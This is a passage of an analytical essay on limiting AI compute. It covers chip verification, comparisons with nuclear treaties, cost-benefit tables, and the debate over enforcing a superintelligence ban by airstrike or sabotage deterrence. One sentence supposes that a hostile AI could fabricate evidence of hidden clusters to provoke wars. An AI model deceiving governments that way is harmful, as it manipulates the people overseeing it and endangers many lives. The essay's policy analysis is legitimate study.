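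The firmest estimates are for small technical burdens, such as the price of location checks. A set of security circuits for limiting how a chip operates would take up less than 1% of an H100, by its designer's figures. The harms from surveillance and concentrated power may be far larger, but they have no standard price like the one regulators use for a statistical life.

### Chips compared with enriched uranium

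*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The technologies have to be more alike if a government wants to copy a nuclear control, because it has to know whether the control would work on chips.

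Enriched uranium and AI chips are both expensive physical goods that inspectors can count, and both pass through a few specialised plants. But detectors can find uranium at borders because it is radioactive, while chips give off no such signal. Trained models have no nuclear equivalent, because anyone who obtains a copy of a dangerous model can duplicate it without repeating the training, whereas every additional bomb needs more uranium. Controlling chips therefore works best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, governments would also have to control the use of chips for running models, which is far more widespread.

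### Civil benefits and the bargain with other states

MIRI's draft offers a bargain like the NPT's, since only members could own large clusters or buy chips freely, and they could keep using existing AI. But the nuclear bargain was easier to define because a state can generate electricity without building a bomb. Scher notes that more powerful AI systems are both more useful and more dangerous, so limiting the danger also limits the benefit.

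The commercial interests are also larger than in earlier treaties. Scher compares AI with the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which was worth roughly $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out. Nvidia alone had a stock market value of about $4 trillion in 2025, 400 times as much, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares the value of a company's shares with the size of a market. Scher guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times as large as the CFC market was. Private companies also lead AI development, while governments have owned nearly all nuclear weapons.

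Several works in Hatz's review treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The MIRI draft avoids this problem between the United States and China by giving each a veto. But it may recreate the problem for other countries, since these two would decide which AI methods everyone else could use. The NPT is also unequal, yet nearly every state joined it. According to one argument Hatz reports, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

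One difference may favour an AI treaty. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builders along with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would have a strong reason to comply, but those who expected to keep control would be tempted to break the treaty for a chance of decisive power over their rivals.

### Whether inspection could work

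The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals. Inspectors could use similar tools to confirm that chips stay in a data centre. They would find it harder to tell what the chips are computing, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Inspectors used neutron detectors to solve a comparable problem for missiles under the INF Treaty.

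Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's use of power, memory and networks. It was 95% accurate in tests, but the tests used ordinary workloads whose operators were not trying to hide anything. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. If 10 in every 1,000 jobs were forbidden training runs and the software misjudged 5% of jobs of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 permitted jobs. Inspectors would need other evidence to tell them apart.

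In 2023 Mauricio Baker argued that, with certain preparations, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become as manageable as those of verifying nuclear arms control. According to Hatz's summary, governments would need to concentrate on hardware and develop technical methods and institutions in advance. Ansari's study rates 20 hardware controls by their readiness and finds that the ones a treaty most needs tend to be the least developed.

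Inspectors could visit data centres now. A reliable meter inside each chip to count its calculations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. If work began in 2026, such meters could be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects the small number of chip factories to let governments require the meters until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Baker may therefore be right about what is possible, but it may not happen if governments start too late.

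Ansari does not think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. IAEA seals can be broken, but not without leaving evidence, and a similar standard for chips would let inspectors detect a violation afterwards. That may be enough for a treaty that limits gradual progress, but it is less reassuring if a single violation could produce a superintelligence before anyone responds. Adequate verification of missiles allowed for a few hidden weapons. Under MIRI's draft, no one anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, so the draft has more in common with a ban on contagious biological weapons.

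### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink rapidly from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A model that would take 16 H100s two years to train today would then take them a week, and its training run would need no approval under the draft's original limits.

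Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the threshold based on tests of how capable new models are at each level of computing power. But if the threshold keeps falling, it will eventually cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither practical nor right to monitor.

The length of a halt therefore depends on how well the research limits work. If they slowed the improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5 a year, a hundredfold fall in the computing requirement would take about 11 years. Delaying that fall for 20 years would require keeping the improvement below a factor of 1.26 a year. Sudden advances could shorten these periods. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7 on its own.

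A government that finds research limits unacceptable may still favour a cap, but should expect to gain years from it rather than decades. Scher and colleagues think their plan would have worked if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but warn that further progress could make it less effective.

### No agreed danger line

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but no comparable figure exists for the computing power needed to build superintelligence. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is cautious because of this uncertainty, and MIRI describes such numbers as guesses.

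A limit on computing power gives no protection if it is too high and sacrifices benefits for little gain in safety if it is too low. The best level depends on how bad each mistake would be. If exceeding the dangerous level would kill everyone, a wide safety margin is favoured even when that loss is treated as finite, but each further reduction in the limit gives up more useful AI. Hatz's review also notes that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Without such agreement, one state may see a wide margin as prudent while another sees an attempt to hold it back.

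### Which limits finite stakes can justify

American regulators' value of a statistical life, $10 million, provides a rough test of each instrument. Dividing a measure's cost per person by this value gives the reduction in each person's risk of death that would justify the measure. The table applies this test to hypothetical costs, assuming a population of 330 million and an average income of $85,000.

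| Measure and assumed cost | Cost per American | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, $10 billion in total | $30 | 0.0003 |
| Export controls, $100 billion in lost sales | $300 | 0.003 |
| Licensing, 0.1% of income for 10 years | $850 | 0.0085 |
| Halt, 1% of income for 20 years | $17,000 | 0.17 |
| Halt, 5% of income for 20 years | $85,000 | 0.85 |

On these assumptions, reporting rules, registries and licensing can be justified without a high probability of extinction. If the risk from AI is 1%, licensing can justify its cost by removing less than a hundredth of that risk. A registry removes little risk on its own, but it makes stronger controls possible later. Export controls are harder to judge because they may worsen relations with China and make a treaty less likely.

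The more expensive halt passes the test only if the danger is much larger. At the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38%, it would fail even if it removed all the risk. At a risk of 3%, it would have to remove more than a quarter of the danger to pass, and at 10%, about a twelfth. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive now and prevent nearly all deaths, many people now alive would also die during a 20-year halt. In that case, even a halt that removed all the risk would benefit people now alive only if the risk were above about 13%. Concern for future generations would lower that figure.

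Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good argument for strict regulation of AI but a weaker one for a halt lasting decades, because nuclear safety rules burden one industry, while a halt could slow medicine and growth everywhere. The 10% figure is also an estimate of the total risk, and a treaty that failed to stop secret projects would remove only part of it.

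If preventing extinction had lexical priority, it would justify a halt of any length that lowered the total risk, whatever the drawbacks in the table. MIRI does not go that far. It says that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths of pause, and that about five years might already reduce the danger substantially. If the stakes are finite, each extension has to prevent enough harm to outweigh its own drawbacks, and the first years of a halt may prevent much more harm than the last. The draft provides for a review every three years, when governments could make that judgment with better evidence about the danger and the benefits they were giving up.

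## The dispute over enforcing compute limits by force

MIRI's draft treaty allows military force as a last resort against a state determined to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed this kind of enforcement in 2023. People still argue about whether he was describing how any serious treaty works or proposing to risk nuclear war over a speculative danger.

### The 2023 proposal

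In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He argued that six months would achieve little, because making superhuman AI safe might take 30 years or more. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and indefinitely halt large training runs worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted them to track every GPU sold, cap the computing power allowed for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved.

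Two passages on enforcement caused most of the argument. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he wrote that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

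He proposed conventional airstrikes and accepted the risk that the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons, but some readers took this as a call for nuclear threats. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* (2023) reported that he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that kept researching AI. He later wrote that he saw no reason to give up the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

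In another clarification, Yudkowsky went further than in the original essay. He wrote that if the United States, Britain and China believed large training runs might kill everyone, they would not think it in their interest to let Russia build a large GPU cluster, even if Russia was certain to answer a strike with nuclear weapons. He wanted the allies to announce this well in advance, because he thinks unclear warnings helped to start both world wars. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

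On Twitter, someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to people who quoted his reply, he said that enough survivors should remain to form "a viable reproductive population" with a sustainable food supply, since humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He deleted the post because he worried that some people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. One critic who quoted it saw no evidence that he supported a first strike, but thought he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI.

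### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show what the proposal depends on. Suppose that a state outside the treaty is building an unmonitored data centre and that, if nobody stops it, there is a 10% chance that the resulting AI will kill all 8 billion people. A conventional strike would prevent this half the time, since the state might have hidden some chips or copied its model elsewhere. The strike therefore avoids

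0.1 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 400 million expected deaths.

Suppose also that the strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people. That adds 100 million expected deaths, so on average the strike prevents four times as many deaths as it causes. But if the chance of extinction is 1%, the strike prevents only 40 million expected deaths, and the coalition should not strike.

| Chance that the data centre causes extinction | Expected deaths a strike avoids | Break-even risk of war |
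|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | 2% |
| 2.5% | 100 million | 5% |
| 10% | 400 million | 20% |
| 50% | 2 billion | 100% |
| 99% | 3.96 billion | None (justified even if war is certain) |

A worse war lowers these limits. If the war would kill 5 billion people, the break-even risk in the third row falls from 20% to 8%.

The first column shows the risk from one data centre, which may be far smaller than the total risk from AI. A participant in the 2023 debate put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century above 10%, but the risk from any single system trained in the next five years below 1%. Someone with those views could support a worldwide treaty and still oppose bombing a data centre that broke it.

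Defenders of enforcement can reply that the strike also protects the treaty. Suppose the data centre carries a 1% risk of extinction, but tolerating it has a 30% chance of making the treaty collapse, which would bring back a 10% risk. The violation then adds about 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A strike that works half the time would avoid 160 million expected deaths, again more than the 100 million it would cause. This reply requires evidence that one violation would lead to others, and that a strike would keep other states in the treaty rather than frighten them out of it.

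### Whether the argument needs infinite stakes

The calculation treats extinction as a finite loss of 8 billion lives. Yudkowsky's statement that preventing extinction takes priority over preventing nuclear war is compatible with finite stakes as well as with lexical priority. A person can consistently believe that extinction is worse than nuclear war and still reject a large increase in the chance of war in exchange for a small reduction in the chance of extinction. His phrase "some risk" also suggests a limit to the risk he would accept.

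Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so his argument does not need infinite value. With a 99% chance of extinction, even a strike that was sure to start a war killing 2 billion people would save lives on average. Most of his disagreement with critics is therefore about probability. Some participants in the 2023 debate found it odd for anyone's view of such a policy to depend on whether the risk of extinction was 10% or 90%. In the example, a strike with a 5% risk of war would save lives on average at either level, but one certain to start the war would do so only at 90%.

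His comment about Russia requires a stronger assumption. If the data centre has only "some risk" of causing extinction, say 10%, even a strike that was certain to work would prevent only 800 million expected deaths, less than half the toll of a war that was certain to kill 2 billion. The strike could still be justified if Russia would retaliate only on a small scale, such as by destroying one city, or if future people count. With the original 50% chance of success, the expected lives saved would equal the 2 billion lost in a certain war if extinction would also prevent 32 billion future lives, because 0.1 × 0.5 × (8 + 32) billion = 2 billion. The argument would then no longer rest on the interests of living people alone, although 32 billion is finite and far below Bostrom's 10^52.

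The deleted remark is the hardest to defend by counting only people alive today. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that left 100 million survivors and certainly prevented superintelligence would be better than a superintelligence that was certain to kill everyone. But if the chance of extinction were 98%, superintelligence would cause 7.84 billion expected deaths, fewer than the war's 7.9 billion. Unless extinction is nearly certain, the remark depends on the value of humanity's long-term future, as his mention of reaching the stars suggests.

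### Threats against nuclear-armed states

A critic of the 2023 essay asked readers to imagine the roles reversed, with China's leader, Xi Jinping, announcing that AI is an imminent threat to humanity and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centres in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of the United States complying at less than 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect further ultimatums if they gave in. They might speed up their research and move it out of reach of bombs. China would then have to back down or start a war. VICE also argued that an airstrike by either country on the other's data centres would certainly cause a war.

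The usual reply is that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. In the example, suppose nine out of ten states would abandon the data centre if a coalition credibly threatened to destroy it. The threat then prevents 760 million expected deaths, while the risk of war adds only 10 million, because the coalition attacks in one case out of ten.

Against a great power, the policy may cause more expected deaths than it avoids. If the chance of compliance is 1% and a strike has a 50% chance of starting the war, the policy would avoid 404 million expected deaths and cause 990 million.

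Yudkowsky's more recent example avoids this problem. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks the United States and China should sincerely tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since its leaders know how that would end for them. But he would accept the risk, because otherwise any nuclear-armed state could break a system that protects everyone.

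A joint threat from the United States and China would carry more weight than a threat from one against the other. But in 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb, planners predicted that a conventional war would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, and the United States chose to negotiate. A government deterred then would have to believe that AI is much more dangerous than a North Korean bomb before it would use force to enforce compute limits.

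*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that leaders who held this belief would join a treaty to save their own lives, without needing to be threatened. It suggests that people who expect defections are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. Such leaders might well take the gamble, but a coalition of the United States, China, Russia and other powers could still change their incentives.

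This reply is reasonable if the great powers agree and only weaker states stay out. It does not help much if the state that sees a 95% chance of success is itself a great power. Yudkowsky's 2023 plan included that case, and the objection about failed threats is most convincing there.

### Milder measures and mistaken intelligence

Critics also doubted that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have to do so. They argued that it could spend trillions of dollars on safety research and employ far more people, and that it could deal with a rogue state through sanctions or by cutting off its internet access and chip supply. Research on that scale would also make a new system less likely to cause extinction, which would weaken the case for attacking.

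Defenders answer that they want force only after such measures fail. The order matters even if sanctions usually fail. Suppose sanctions carry no risk of war and stop the data centre 40% of the time. Trying them first and attacking only if they fail saves a net 500 million lives in expectation, compared with 300 million for attacking at once. Attacking at once is better only if the state has more than a 40% chance of finishing its dangerous system while the coalition waits. A coalition that expected a superintelligence within weeks might believe the chance was that high, but it would need good evidence about how close the project was.

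Intelligence may also report a data centre that does not exist, much as American intelligence was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003. In the main example, a strike on an innocent site has the same 5% risk of war and no benefit, so attacking does more good than harm on average only if more than one alarm in four is real. Software that recognises AI training would not meet that standard by itself if, as in the earlier example, only about one alarm in six was real.

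A treaty member can disprove a false alarm by admitting inspectors. A state that has refused to join has probably refused inspections too, so a coalition would have the least information about the states it is most likely to threaten. One critic added that an AI that wanted to harm humanity could exploit this by spreading false evidence of hidden clusters to provoke governments into war. The coalition can guard against such mistakes by requiring independent sources and warning the suspected state before any attack, but each precaution gives a real violator more time.

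### States that never agreed to the limit

Another objection concerns consent. One critic imagined a small country, such as Uganda, that stays out of the treaty and builds an AI to find a cure for a disease common among its people. Foreign governments order it to stop, and bomb the project when it refuses. The critic thought it would be wrong to attack a country for breaking rules it had never accepted, even if those governments offered compensation.

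Yudkowsky accepts that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance that threatened outsiders would be extraordinary. He argues, however, that the danger would not stay inside the country that created it. In the 2026 essay, he compares three kinds of product. If a product endangers only willing customers who understand the risk, he would usually leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make different rules. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks governments should deal with it through international negotiations and treaties.

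People elsewhere have not consented to the risk from the data centre, so consent alone does not favour the builder. But this argument works only to the extent that the danger is real. It gives no reason to bomb a medical system that is too weak to threaten anyone abroad, and MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical AI. When the danger is uncertain, bombing the data centre and leaving it alone both impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and bombing also deliberately kills some of them.

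Nuclear history offers little precedent for attacking states because they refused to sign a treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan all stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and no coalition of the treaty's members bombed them for it. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the treaty before other states attacked their nuclear sites, and Israel led or carried out many of these attacks.

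The precedents that supporters cite give limited support for enforcing compute limits by force. Yudkowsky pointed to Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. He thought that without it, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Some historians think the raid sped up Iraq's programme instead. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for a treaty limiting compute and for enforcing it by force. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not authorise those strikes, and inspectors lost access to the bombed sites afterwards. The strikes show that governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but they were a decision by two governments about a rival, not treaty members enforcing an agreed rule.

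A defender can reply that a Pakistani or Israeli bomb never threatened all of humanity, so we can infer little from restraint towards those states about how governments should treat superintelligence. That is a fair point about what governments ought to do, but they will act on it only if they see the two dangers as differently as Yudkowsky does.

### Force that works like law

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Critics of the movement for an AI ban had argued that anyone who believed AI might cause extinction would have to support violence. In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished lawful force from individual violence. He argued that in a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, so they can predict and avoid it, as they avoid prison by paying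 their taxes. He wants an AI ban to work the same way, with all the expensive specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

He also argued that individual violence could not stop superintelligence. If someone ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. If the researcher about to make the next advance stopped work, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Only a rule that applied everywhere could prevent extinction, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous as one built in the United States. He wrote that desperation would not make violence work, just as killing puppies would not cure a child's cancer however certain the diagnosis was.

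This argument fits finite stakes better than infinite ones, since an infinite loss might seem to justify even an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Yudkowsky avoids that conclusion by arguing that violence hurts the cause by reducing public sympathy for it. Some readers doubted his claim that violent movements fail, citing successful revolutions. But a revolution that replaces one government is a poor model for a ban that has to work in every country at once.

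The same test applies to airstrikes. A strike may raise the risk of extinction if it drives a project underground or leads other states to start secret projects. If it does, the severity of extinction cannot justify the strike.

The comparison with domestic law also has a weak point, because citizens usually face police and courts that are not parties to the dispute, whereas a coalition enforcing an AI ban would write the rule, judge whether a rival had broken it and carry out the punishment. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which any permanent member can veto. A strike on a state that had never joined the treaty might therefore be illegal. One reader of the essay objected that states also use force capriciously, so state control does not by itself make violence predictable.

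A precise rule would answer part of this objection. MIRI's draft requires states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, so a government can tell in advance whether a facility would break the rule. If the rule instead covered only AI that seemed dangerous, each government would have to guess how its rivals would interpret it. Another writer suggested giving the enforcing body an extremely narrow mandate, so that states would have less reason to fear it would later interfere in other matters.

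### The rejoinder that international law cannot do the job

A 2026 reply to Yudkowsky agreed that attacks on AI researchers are wrong and counterproductive, but argued that international law could not prevent extinction, because powerful states break agreements whenever they want to. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of Ukraine in 2014 and began a full invasion in 2022, and no other country's army came to Ukraine's defence.

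The reply also disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Soviet and American leaders each expected to lose a nuclear war, but many people expect whoever builds superintelligence first to win decisively. They will act on that belief even if it is wrong. The states that would have to enforce a ban often make strong commitments and then retreat when enforcement requires sacrifices. A rival that has noticed this may not believe even a sincere threat of airstrikes.

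Critics also argued that enforcers might have no clear target to strike, because a determined state could spread a training run across tens of thousands of ordinary servers in many places, or find methods that need much less computing power. One defender answered that distant servers exchange data too slowly for efficient training, and that a project using even 1% of the world's ordinary processors would be easy to notice. The possibility of better algorithms is harder to answer, and the same defender agreed that a treaty might have to limit research into them.

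The most serious objection was that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because it would stop cautious companies while authoritarian governments continued in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The author feared that a superintelligence under such a government might bring about something worse than extinction. One defender replied that the risk of that outcome should be compared with and without a treaty. A treaty might raise the chance that an autocracy causes it by one percentage point but lower the chance that uncontrolled AI causes it by five.

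Defenders also pointed out that unreliable laws can achieve something. North Korea badly wanted a nuclear bomb, but took 21 years to test one after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries gave Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money without believing that the war threatened humanity. One defender thought that even a flawed AI treaty would gain at least a decade, because China would take that long to catch up if American companies stopped. That seems optimistic, since Chinese companies already train models above the limit in MIRI's draft. But a treaty that gained only a few years could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time well and enforcing it did not require a war between great powers.

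The rejoinder is stronger as a criticism of Yudkowsky's optimism than as a case against trying. Its author admitted having no good alternative and mainly called for a wider search for solutions. The rejoinder does give governments a reason to be careful about threats, because a coalition that threatens an airstrike and then backs down may leave the treaty weaker than if it had threatened only sanctions.

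### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes how force might restrain AI development without an international ban. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage, and major powers have strong reasons to stop a rival from gaining an overwhelming advantage. If each state expects others to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, it may decide not to make one.

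Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny recommending attacks on AI facilities. They say they are analysing incentives that states already have and suggesting how to turn those incentives into stable deterrence. They contrast their approach with calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, and with proposals to use advanced AI to disable all the world's GPUs.

Barnett and Scher think that mutual threats of sabotage may emerge by default. They describe measures ranging from launching cyberattacks and corrupting models to, in more extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. States might act because they fear that a rival will succeed or that it will lose control of its AI.

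The case for MAIM can rest on finite stakes, because a government that thinks extinction is unlikely may still fear military defeat. Mild sabotage also has a lower risk of war than an airstrike. Suppose a data centre carries a 1% risk of extinction, and a cyberattack has a 25% chance of stopping it and a 0.5% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people. The cyberattack would prevent 20 million expected deaths and cause 10 million. At the same risk of extinction, an airstrike with the chances in the main example would prevent 40 million expected deaths and cause 100 million.

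Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. They think governments can increase both abilities. A state that sees too little may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. If its ability to sabotage is too limited, it may conclude that it has to choose between bombing and defeat.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a similar concern about rivals that cannot use cyberattacks or sabotage. Such a state is more likely to escalate if it believes that an opponent is about to gain a decisive advantage, because it may see few other ways to survive. The paper also warns that someone may fail to receive or understand an order, a known danger in nuclear crises. It argues that this deterrence is likely to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms keep making powerful AI easier to build. If the rivals have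 not reduced the threats they pose to each other before deterrence ends, escalation seems plausible.

Deterrence may also lead states to build AI systems that strongly favour their own side, so that they can compete while policing their rivals. The paper considers whether such systems would be more likely to seek power for themselves, but it does not conclude that racing is safer. An unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, while deterrence could slow development and give researchers more time to solve the main safety problems.

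MAIM also has a difficulty that mutual assured destruction largely avoided. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage has to happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computing power that would take. Two governments could therefore disagree honestly about whether a project justified an attack. Deterrence could complement a treaty with a numerical limit. The treaty would reduce this uncertainty by defining a violation, and each state's ability to sabotage the others would give them a reason to comply before anyone considered airstrikes.

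### The strikes on Amazon data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf region. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted cloud services, showing that a state much weaker than the United States can damage a major technology company's facilities. Large data centres are hard to hide or move, and they depend on vulnerable power and cooling equipment.

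Damaging a data centre is easier than ending an AI project. A cloud company can move some customers' work to other regions, and an AI developer with a copy of its model elsewhere can resume training if it has enough chips. A government that expected an attack could disperse its chips, build underground or add air defences. The strikes on Amazon therefore support the assumption that a coalition could hit a known data centre, but they do not show that such strikes would stop a determined state half the time, as assumed in the main example.

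The strikes also provide little evidence about whether such an attack would start a war. The United States and Iran were already fighting, so any response to the strikes was part of a larger conflict. A peacetime attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state might provoke a very different reaction. The strikes suggest that a state at war may treat commercial data centres as targets. If governments come to see AI facilities as military assets, a coalition may find it harder to convince a rival that an airstrike on one is a limited act of enforcement rather than the start of a wider attack.

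Iran's strikes hit ordinary cloud facilities, which a compute treaty would allow to operate under inspection. Iran was not enforcing a limit on computing power, and it gave no treaty warning that offered a supervised shutdown as a way to comply. The strikes therefore cannot show whether states would obey a clear rule backed by a joint threat, or whether the United States and China would carry out that threat against a nuclear-armed state that refused.
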